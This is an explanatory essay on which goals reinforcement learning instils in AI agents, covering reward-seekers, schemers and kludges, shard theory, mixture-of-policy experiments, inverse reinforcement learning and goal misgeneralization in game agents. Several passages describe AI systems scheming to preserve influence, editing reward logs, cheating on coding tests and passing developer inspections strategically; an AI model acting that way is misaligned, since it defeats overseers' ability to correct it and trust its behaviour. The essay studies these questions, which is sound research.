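Deployment is the period when the AI does useful work. One can predict how well a motivation will do by finding what it aims at on the graph and asking whether competently pursuing that aim would also increase the motivation's influence. An agent that wants to pass only correct tests does fairly well, but loses reward whenever a test is faulty and only a wrong answer would pass.

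Which goals training selects can also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number to appear in the log files. If it can't alter the logs, its best plan is to do the task well, and training strengthens the motivation. If it learns to edit the logs without changing the reward that the optimiser uses, the editing doesn't cause training to strengthen the motivation.

### Three motivations that earn the same reward

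On this graph, three kinds of motivation are maximally fit, meaning that no other motivation would gain more influence.

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that comes just before it on the graph. The most familiar example is a reward-seeker. Schemers want something that comes after influence, such as the largest possible number of paper clips in the long run, and they need influence to get it. A kludge is a set of separate motivations, such as passing correct tests, passing faulty ones and pleasing the reward model, which together earn as much reward as possible.

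| Motivation | Why the agent makes a test pass | Does the narrow goal derive from a general one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Passing raises its reward | Yes, as a means |
| Scheming | Passing raises its reward, which preserves its influence, which will let it make paper clips | Yes, through a longer chain of means |
| Kludge | It wants tests to pass | No |

The table simplifies in two ways. An agent with a kludge may still want some things as means, such as reading the test file to pass the test, but it has no further goal behind its separate ones. A schemer's ultimate goal can also vary with the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, schemed for animal welfare in some experiments and for its own long-run harmlessness in others, so scheming doesn't require a single goal that covers everything.

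A reward-seeker also does not have to work out what earns reward before every action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, notes that an agent could store most of this reasoning as habits. Those habits would resemble the maze agent's stored value of 9 for gems. The agent would count as a reward-seeker only if it changed its habits when it found that they no longer led to reward.

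There are also several general goals close to reward. An influence-seeker, for example, wants to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, and would give up reward to do so. Developers could try to tell it apart from a reward-seeker by credibly offering the AI high reward for doing something harmful, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker accepts, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker declines. In ordinary training the two behave the same, because more reward means more influence.

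The goals that developers intend may not be maximally fit. If ignoring an instruction sometimes earns more reward, training puts some pressure on the agent to ignore it. But real training stops well short of the optimum, and many current models probably finish it without trying some of the cheats that would raise their reward. Fitness is therefore only one factor. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit prior" for everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely to arise. The three kinds in the table earn equal reward, so which of them arises depends on the prior.

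The basic graph also assumes that developers train a model once and then release it. In practice, they inspect the model and often train it again. This selects against reward-seekers that fail honest tests, but may favour schemers because they have a reason to pass.

In May 2026, Mallen wrote that the original account should have put more emphasis on what the model omits, above all the effect of an AI's own reflection on what it values. Mallen thinks this reflection, which would include value systematization, might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects something like culture to matter as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with one another, since much of what people want comes from their culture and not from natural selection. A model that leaves out both reflection and culture is more useful for predicting an agent's goals at the end of training than after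 a year of work alongside other agents.

### The case for one general goal

A single goal that applies in every situation may take fewer of a network's parameters to represent than a separate motivation for each kind of task. Training also reinforces it on more tasks. Training on coding strengthens a wish to pass tests, and training on customer service strengthens a wish to please customers, but both could strengthen a wish for reward.

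The same reasoning favours reward-seeking over scheming. A schemer needs extra computation amounting to "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". If seeking reward is the best strategy throughout training, this extra computation never changes what the agent does, and Redwood Research suggests that it might atrophy. The agent would then want reward for its own sake, much as Allport's sailor, who first went to sea for the money, came to want the sea itself.

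An argument in the other direction is that a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, whereas few goals count as fitness-seeking. The number of goals matters only if training selects somewhat evenly among the possible ones. Training on coding tasks seems less likely to give an agent an arbitrary goal about the distant future than a goal about code.

General goals have their clearest advantage on new tasks. Suppose an agent has learned to pass tests and now has to write a report for a grader who likes short sentences. Its goal of passing tests gives it no guidance, but it can work out what the grader will like. Any tendency to aim at reward will produce short sentences, and training will strengthen that tendency. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising text, because a general pattern helps with more of the training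 text.

*Physics of RL* (2026) describes a mathematical model of this process. The model sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Suppose it reasons about reward in 10% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of these, but succeeds in only 50% of the others. Its average success rate is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53

Attempts that involve reasoning about reward do better than average, so training makes them more common. But the agent also gets better at the task without such reasoning, which is how it makes 90% of its attempts. If these attempts become as successful early enough, reasoning about reward loses its advantage and may remain rare.

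Adding tasks changes which goals training favors if what the agent learns on one task carries over to others. In the post's simulations, training selected reward-seeking more often as the tasks became more varied, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the task-specific skills. The less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be for training to select it. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

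The post presents this as a hypothesis that has not yet been tested experimentally. It assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the agent when it reasons about reward. It also counts an agent as reward-seeking even if it wants reward only as a means to something else, so the result doesn't imply that training favours wanting reward for its own sake. One commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over between tasks. Varied training may therefore favour anything widely useful, and an agent with broad skills and many narrow goals would also do well.

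Training may also be less varied than it looks. Developers might score thousands of coding tasks in the same two ways, with tests and a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers will use only a few kinds of reward, so an agent would need only one motivation for each. If so, the number of tasks matters less than the number of ways to earn reward.

### The case for many narrow goals

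Narrow goals can save computation. The rule "if a test fails, read the error message" is quicker to apply than reasoning that starts from reward. This advantage is limited, because an agent with a general goal can use the same shortcut as long as it notices when the shortcut fails.

What the agent is thinking about when it gets reward matters more. As with Turner's AI that puts trash in a can, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so thoughts about reward get stronger only if the agent was having them. In "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner also rejects arguments based on theorems that reinforcement learning ends in the best possible policy. These theorems assume that the agent explores its options thoroughly, but a person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to seek it, however rewarding it would be.

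*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2022, Turner assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals. But language models learn about reward from text before any reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously. The argument for narrow goals therefore applies better to a maze agent that starts with no knowledge than to a language model.

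Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a computation that activates in particular contexts and steers behaviour. According to *Shard Theory*, the Alignment Forum's summary, a shard that leads to reward becomes more likely to activate again in similar circumstances. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and over time the person acquires a "friendship" shard.

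A shard can contain goals that derive from one another. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* recounts another of Pope and Turner's examples, in which a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move towards it, and eventually to work out where it might be. Moving towards the pouch is a means to juice. But the theory doesn't require a further goal to explain why the same person wants both juice and friends. Reward strengthened both desires, and it can be their common cause without the person wanting it.

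Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) argues that even an agent that plans ahead to get what it wants need not want reward. Byrnes compares such a system to an agent with desires and a demon that edits them, where the demon represents the learning algorithm. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire but the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about. Together, the two act as a reward-maximiser, but the agent itself pursues whatever desires the demon has given it.

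Byrnes uses this picture to explain why early desires tend to last. A child learns that eating candy leads to a certain reward. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain go with the same reward. By then, the child already expects the reward from candy. If the child expects 10 and gets 10, the error is 0 and there is nothing to correct, so learning about the brain signals doesn't produce a desire for them. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".

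This gives narrow goals a head start, but mainly on familiar tasks. When the coding agent has to write its first report, its old desires no longer predict the reward, so prediction errors return and a thought about reward may get the credit. Byrnes expects that people, and perhaps AIs, will want reward to some extent along with other things. He also expects their desires to conflict, because the demon's rules of thumb can make the same plan attractive when the agent thinks of it one way and unattractive when it thinks of it another.

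Byrnes suggests that animals also learn predictions such as "this plan will lead to eating salt", and that older parts of the brain assign value to those predictions according to the body's current needs. A rat short of salt can then seek it without first learning by trial and error that salt has become valuable. Balleine's rats, by contrast, had to eat a food while full before they worked less for it. In Byrnes's design, a narrow desire depends on a general need, even though the animal may have no goal of meeting its needs in general. An engineer could build an AI the same way.

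Some experimental evidence suggests that the order of learning matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek an object of one colour and shape, and then trained most of them to seek another. Agents often continued to value features of the first object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. For example, an agent that moves from black crosses to red crosses should value red less than one that moves from black rings to red crosses. "Finders keepers" would predict this, because the cross shape already leads the agent to its reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first shape what it learns. Mallen and Shlegeris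 accept that their graph won't help much if such effects are strong, because it leaves out the order of events.

Narrow goals can also survive by applying in different contexts. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes an agent that weighs its goals against each other everywhere from one that pursues different goals in different circumstances. For example, someone who volunteers with activists and also has an office job might serve each group's aims wholeheartedly while with that group. They would miss an easy chance to help the activists through the job, which someone who weighed both aims at once would take. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a similar split in an Anthropic experiment, where a model cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

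Kokotajlo and two colleagues guessed how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined future AI that could do the work of a research engineer. They gave 50%, 5% and 20% for reward, and 80%, 90% and 80% for goals that change with the circumstances. Their guesses show that people who expect the same kind of training can disagree tenfold about reward while agreeing that goals will probably depend on context.

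### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied selection in a setting where they knew the competitors in advance. They consider a model that behaves like a mixture of several fixed policies:

π<sub>w</sub>(y | x) = w<sub>1</sub>π<sub>1</sub>(y | x) + w<sub>2</sub>π<sub>2</sub>(y | x) + … + w<sub>N</sub>π<sub>N</sub>(y | x)

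Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and the weight w<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model responds according to policy i. The weights add up to 1. Each comes from an adjustable score η<sub>i</sub>, and a higher score means a larger weight. If r<sub>i</sub> is the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture, training changes the scores at the rate

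dη<sub>i</sub>/dt = w<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> − R̄)

Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so their scores initially change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The third policy loses weight, and the gap between the first two widens although both earn the same reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that both effects are general, as long as the policies don't all earn the same reward. The weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum shrinks towards zero. Among policies that earn the maximum, the ratio of a larger weight to a smaller one keeps growing. This second result depends on the training method, since the ratio stays constant under a variant called natural gradient ascent. The proof does not establish whether one of the best policies eventually has all the weight.

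If a model contained a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge as fixed policies, and all three earned equal reward, training would remove policies that earned less but wouldn't favour any of the three for its structure. The outcome would depend on their starting weights, which in turn depend on the simplicity, speed and early learning that the two sides argue about.

To see whether a real language model behaves like such a mixture, the researchers built one with two policies, which they named Alice and Bob:

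1. They took multiple-choice science questions and put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each. Both labels went with the same questions.
2. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 example responses. Alice gives her name, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob gives his name and does the reverse. Afterwards, the model responded as each about half the time.
3. They used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A. The model earned reward for correct answers only, whichever name it gave.

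The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that the original model scored before any of this training. Its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, because Alice refuses those questions. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to respond as Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to 0.

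When Alice's share doubled from half to all, accuracy rose by less than double because the researchers measured it using only the model's most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances between Alice and Bob. In a preliminary check that sampled responses according to their probability, accuracy doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The effect also appeared in other models:

| Starting model | Accuracy under the trained label | Accuracy under the other label |
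|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

The result did not depend on the artificial labels either. In one variation, Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17.2% to 34.3% and lowered accuracy on science from 36.5% to 0%. In another variation, the policies had no names but reasoned in different languages. The English policy answered under label A, and the Chinese policy answered under label B. After training on label B, the model reasoned in Chinese 95% of the time even under label A, where its accuracy dropped from 55% to 11%.

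A larger version had six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to 0% on the others.

The last version used years as labels. Each policy had a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026, and it answered questions up to that year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 policy dominant, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0. No policy in the mixture answered 2027 questions, so reweighting the policies could not produce a correct answer.

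In these models, answering under one label and refusing under the other become more or less frequent together because both depend on which policy the model follows. Neither behaviour is a means to the other, and they need not come from a general goal. An investigator who saw only that training on one label had changed behaviour under the other might wrongly infer a broad goal.

Barzdukas and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that training can improve a model on some questions and ruin it on identical ones without removing its ability to answer. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because the researchers chose which policies the model would contain. If they had included a third policy, Carol, that answers correctly under both labels, training on label A would have rewarded Carol as much as Alice, and the one with the larger starting weight would have increased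 its lead. Little in an ordinary language model's training would have taught it to refuse questions because of a label, so it probably starts with much more weight on Carol than on Alice.

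## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about underlying goals

Someone who saw only the model's answers to questions with label A could not tell Alice from Carol. Similarly, someone who watches an agent only in its training mazes may not be able to tell whether it wants gems or open doors. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have worked out how much such observations leave undetermined and which further observations would help.

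### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each outcome, to produce behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The extracted function is an observer's description of what the agent pursues and how strongly, and it need not match the reward that engineers used in training.

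Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists have used a closely related method to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past responses to tax changes were little help, but a model of what car buyers want could still predict the effect of a cut. Similarly, we want to know trained agents' goals so that we can predict what they would do in situations where their past behaviour is little help.

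Both methods face the same obstacle: many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is trivial. If every outcome earned the same reward, any behaviour would be optimal, so no observation can rule out that the agent wants nothing in particular. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these cases representational and set them aside. They are more concerned with experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions describe different goals but fit the agent's behaviour equally well in the environment where it was observed.

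There is also a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing behaviour:

R<sub>2</sub>(s, a, s′) = R<sub>1</sub>(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The potential Φ assigns each state a number, which is 0 for states that end the episode. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which policies are best. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from a change of units, might change which policies are best.

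Suppose that opening a door requires a gem, earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and that γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 while the agent holds the gem and 0 otherwise.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the gem | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Opening the door | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Discounted total | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

An agent with the shaped reward gains nothing from a gem that it never uses. It seems to want the gem for its own sake, since it earns 4.5 for picking it up, but later penalties cancel this gain. The agent earns 5 less for opening the door than it would under the original reward, and it loses 5 for dropping the gem and 0.5 for each step it carries it. In any maze, it will therefore treat gems as an agent with the original reward does. No test of behaviour can tell the two agents apart, and we don't need to tell them apart to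 predict their behaviour.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would still fit if an observer had unlimited data from one environment. The answer depends partly on how well the agent chooses. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. In one common model, the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

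e<sup>βA(s, a)</sup>

where A(s, a) is 0 for the best action and more negative for worse ones, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and one action is better than another by 1, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often. If the difference is 2, it takes it about 7.4 times as often. The frequency of each mistake therefore shows how strong the preference is.

Even for this agent, Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential-based shaping, and the other arises when actions have uncertain results, because behaviour depends only on an action's average reward. Suppose a button opens a red door half the time and a blue door otherwise. An agent that gets 10 from the red door and nothing from the blue one will press the button as often as an agent that gets 5 from either. If someone rewires the button to open only the blue door, the second agent still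 has a reason to press it but the first does not.

An observer who sees only the paths an agent takes also cannot determine the reward for anything the agent could not reach in that environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to much more general sets of states and actions. It finds that the reward can be determined only up to shaping and changes to the reward for things the agent never does.

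This ambiguity is often harmless while the environment stays the same, because the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour usually make the same actions optimal there. But Skalse and colleagues show that if actions have different results in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly could make almost any action optimal. This result assumes that rewards can depend on which state an action leads to, as they do with the two doors.

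### The badge and the open door

Suppose an agent must pick up a badge to enter a locked room. Under reward A, entering the room earns 1 and the badge earns nothing. Under reward B, the badge earns 0.5 and the room earns 0.5. In training, the badge lies on the way to the room. Agents with either reward pick it up, go in and earn 1, so watching them for longer in training won't show which reward they have.

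Now leave the door open and move the badge, so that fetching it is a detour costing 0.2.

| | Fetch the badge, then enter | Enter without the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked, reward A | 0 + 1 = 1 | Impossible |
| Door locked, reward B | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Impossible |
| Door open, reward A | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Door open, reward B | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 |

When the door is open, the A-agent skips the badge because 1 is more than 0.8, while the B-agent fetches it because 0.8 is more than 0.5. The two hypotheses predict different actions only in this case, so one trial with the open door can separate them even though a million training episodes could not.

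The detour needs a penalty between 0 and 0.5. With no penalty, the A-agent would be indifferent and might pick up the badge anyway. With a penalty above 0.5, the B-agent would skip the badge too. Raising the penalty gradually would also measure how much the agent values the badge, since the B-agent should stop taking the detour at 0.5.

Reward B is similar to a shaped version of A but gives less for entering without a badge. Ignoring discounting, shaping A with a potential of 0.5 for holding the badge outside the room would give 0.5 for picking it up and 0.5 for entering with it, as B does. Entering without a badge would earn the full 1, compared with 0.5 under B, so an agent with the shaped reward would skip the badge when the door is open. Training doesn't determine the reward for entering without a badge, because the locked door makes this impossible.

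Amin and Singh prove that well-chosen environments can eliminate experimental unidentifiability. An observer who can set up any environment with the same states and actions needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to recover the reward function up to its scale and an added constant. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is nearly optimal. These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches. The second assumption rules out the kind of shaping in the gem example.

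Experiments like this take a lot of resources when the subject is a person. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which the learner also chooses the environments, notes that observing a human expert takes more resources than observing an artificial agent. Langosco and colleagues ran a test similar to the open-door test by varying the number of keys and chests in a maze.

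### Agents of unknown rationality

Like the B-agent, an agent that wants only to enter the room might fetch the badge when the door is open, either because it hasn't noticed that the door is open or because it picks up badges out of habit. To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, we also need to know how it turns its goals into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this second part the planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An agent that fetches the badge could fit any of these descriptions:

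| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The badge | It picks the best option |
| To avoid the badge | It picks the worst option |
| Nothing | It would fetch the badge whatever it wanted |
| To perform whatever action it is performing | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three descriptions can't be rejected as too complex, even if they seem contrived. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any correct description must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the last two contain hardly anything else, so they are about as simple as a description can be. The second reverses both the reward and the planner, which makes the program only slightly longer.

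A realistic description of a person would probably be more complicated than these. It would have to include the person's biases, such as letting irrelevant numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally rather than proving it. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

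Observing the agent in more environments may not reveal its goals, because an agent with the opposite goals that always chooses the worst option by its own standards would behave identically in all of them. If a machine meant to help people get what they want inferred the opposite goals from their behaviour, it would work against them.

This problem matters less for predicting what a trained agent will do. The reversed description makes the same predictions about the open door, including whether the agent will still fetch the badge. If we describe the agent as wanting to do whatever it is doing, we can't predict anything until we see what it does. Ordinary failures are more troublesome alternative explanations, but experimenters can check for some of them. They could put the agent in front of an open door with no badge anywhere. If it walks straight in, it knows how to enter without one.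 They could also put the badge somewhere the agent can reach only by an unfamiliar route. An agent that only repeats an old sequence of moves would fail to find it.

### When a means becomes an end

The same ambiguity can cause harm when a machine learns what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables more, or dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

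In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour and a system learns a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge a clip by the reward within it. But people also care about what the clip will lead to, just as someone buying a car thinks about how it will age. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the system learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. They define this conflation as

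r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

up to a change of units and an added constant. Here r is the true reward, V is the value of a state under the best policy, r̂ is the learned reward, and β is the degree of conflation.

Their main example has three states:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave has a small chance ε of succeeding at each step.
2. Leaving takes it to the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on.
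3. Moving on takes it to the end, where the reward is a large number M. It then returns to the common state.

The best policy is to keep cycling. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state but still averages a true reward of 0.97 per step. The table shows what happens if β is 0.05.

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Learned reward |
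|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97.1 = 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 99.0 = 99.95 |

The learned reward for the end is almost exactly right, but going round now averages only 1.02 per step in learned reward, while staying at the means gives 3.9. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there forever and get a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to cause this.

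The harm depends on how long the agent takes to get back to the end. If ε is 0.9, the agent can go round in about three steps, and staying at the means looks better only when β exceeds roughly 0.94. If ε is 0.99, going round is best even when β is 1, so even a system that learned value alone would do no harm.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment dangerous. The agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and some states that it can visit often have high value but a reward well below average. The badge example lacks the second property if the agent can pick up the badge only once. The B-agent treats the badge as half of what matters, but this mistake leads only to a detour of 0.2.

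Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they say their definition is probably too strict for real settings. But something similar has happened in practice. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist's learned reward favours short periods of resistance, the AI might keep producing these and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming.

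The people who gave the feedback wanted the agent to climb the ladder so that it could get the key, but the agent could acquire the goal of being on the ladder without wanting the key at all. An agent's narrow goal can therefore derive from a more general goal held by the people who supplied the training signal without deriving from any other goal of the agent's own. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, because an agent that stayed on the ladder would gradually lose the reward it had gained by climbing.

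### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

All these methods compare only goals that the observer has already thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this is a fundamental problem for any attempt to measure an agent's goals. Behavioural measures, such as one by MacDermott and colleagues, test how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal. Internal measures look for signs of a goal inside the network, for example with probes. Both require a list of goals to test for.

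Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can draw up such a list. If a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and it is hard to find a general way to distinguish the longer description from the shorter one. They also point out that if the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random fits that goal as well as any other behaviour.

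Rajcic and Søgaard also object to internal measures because different networks might pursue the same goal in different ways, so findings about some may not apply to others. A goal may also depend on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse might find cheese reliably while representing only something yellow. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that measurements show only how well a system fits the observer's model.

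A behavioural test can only compare the explanations it includes. The open-door test distinguishes reward A from reward B, but an agent that wants anything made of plastic would also fetch a plastic badge, so fetching it doesn't show that the agent wants badges in particular.

The comparisons can still be objective. Once someone has specified rewards A and B, the agent's behaviour at the open door determines which is the better predictor. An experimenter could also answer many of the questions about the mouse, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece. Wanting cheese makes no difference in the maze without cheese, which is a reason to run the test in a maze where it does. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters to us, we don't need to choose between them.

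Rajcic and Søgaard also tested an internal measure. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. The result is weak evidence about agents because the networks only classified data points, and on Butlin's account a system that has learned only to do that isn't pursuing any goal. The classifier also used raw weights, whereas probes use a network's activity while it runs.

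Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers watch how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations rather than measure the agents' goals. This would help with a weakness of the simpler models, which assume that nobody else in an agent's environment is making plans. But researchers still have to decide which situations to simulate, and to choose well they need some idea of what the agents' goals might be. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

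Testing whether an agent has a narrow goal because of a particular general one is easier than identifying all its goals, since both candidate goals are already specified. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse's desire for cheese might really be a desire to relieve hunger. Balleine tested much the same question in an experiment with well-fed rats.

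## What game and maze agents pursue outside their training

By 2016, writers on AI safety were discussing how a trained agent might stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues tested for this by training agents to play simple video games and then changing one feature of each game. One agent controlled a simulated mouse that looked for cheese. As with Balleine's rats, we can ask what the agent is after when it goes for the food.

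The agents in these experiments clearly pursued the wrong thing, but the reason is less clear. An agent may have begun to pursue a means for its own sake, or it may have learned a general goal other than the intended one. It may also have learned only to react to how something looks on the screen.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points of reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

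Moving right had always led to the coin in training, but it seems to have been a means to that end only from the designers' point of view. The agent may never have had the coin as a goal. The training method has the network output both an action and an estimate of future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. Rohin Shah and other DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Apparently it got coins only when it happened to run into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

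Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent instead wanted to reach it. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's actions best, even though "reach the wall" fits its reward estimates better. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop. Moving right is an odd sort of goal because no outcome would satisfy it, but the agent was flexible enough to get past obstacles in levels it had never seen.

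When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah's team spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then went for coins wherever they were.

In one of the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it kept going there when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

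### Keys, shields and a misleading guide

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent more plausibly pursues a means as an end. It collects keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. It was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless and fetching the extra ones delayed its reward.

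The reward here was correct, unlike in the cases Marklund and colleagues discuss, and picking up a key never earned any reward. But training can still attach value to keys, as it attached a value of 9 to gems in the earlier example. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may also have been easier to learn as a goal than opening chests, because the agent succeeds at it more often.

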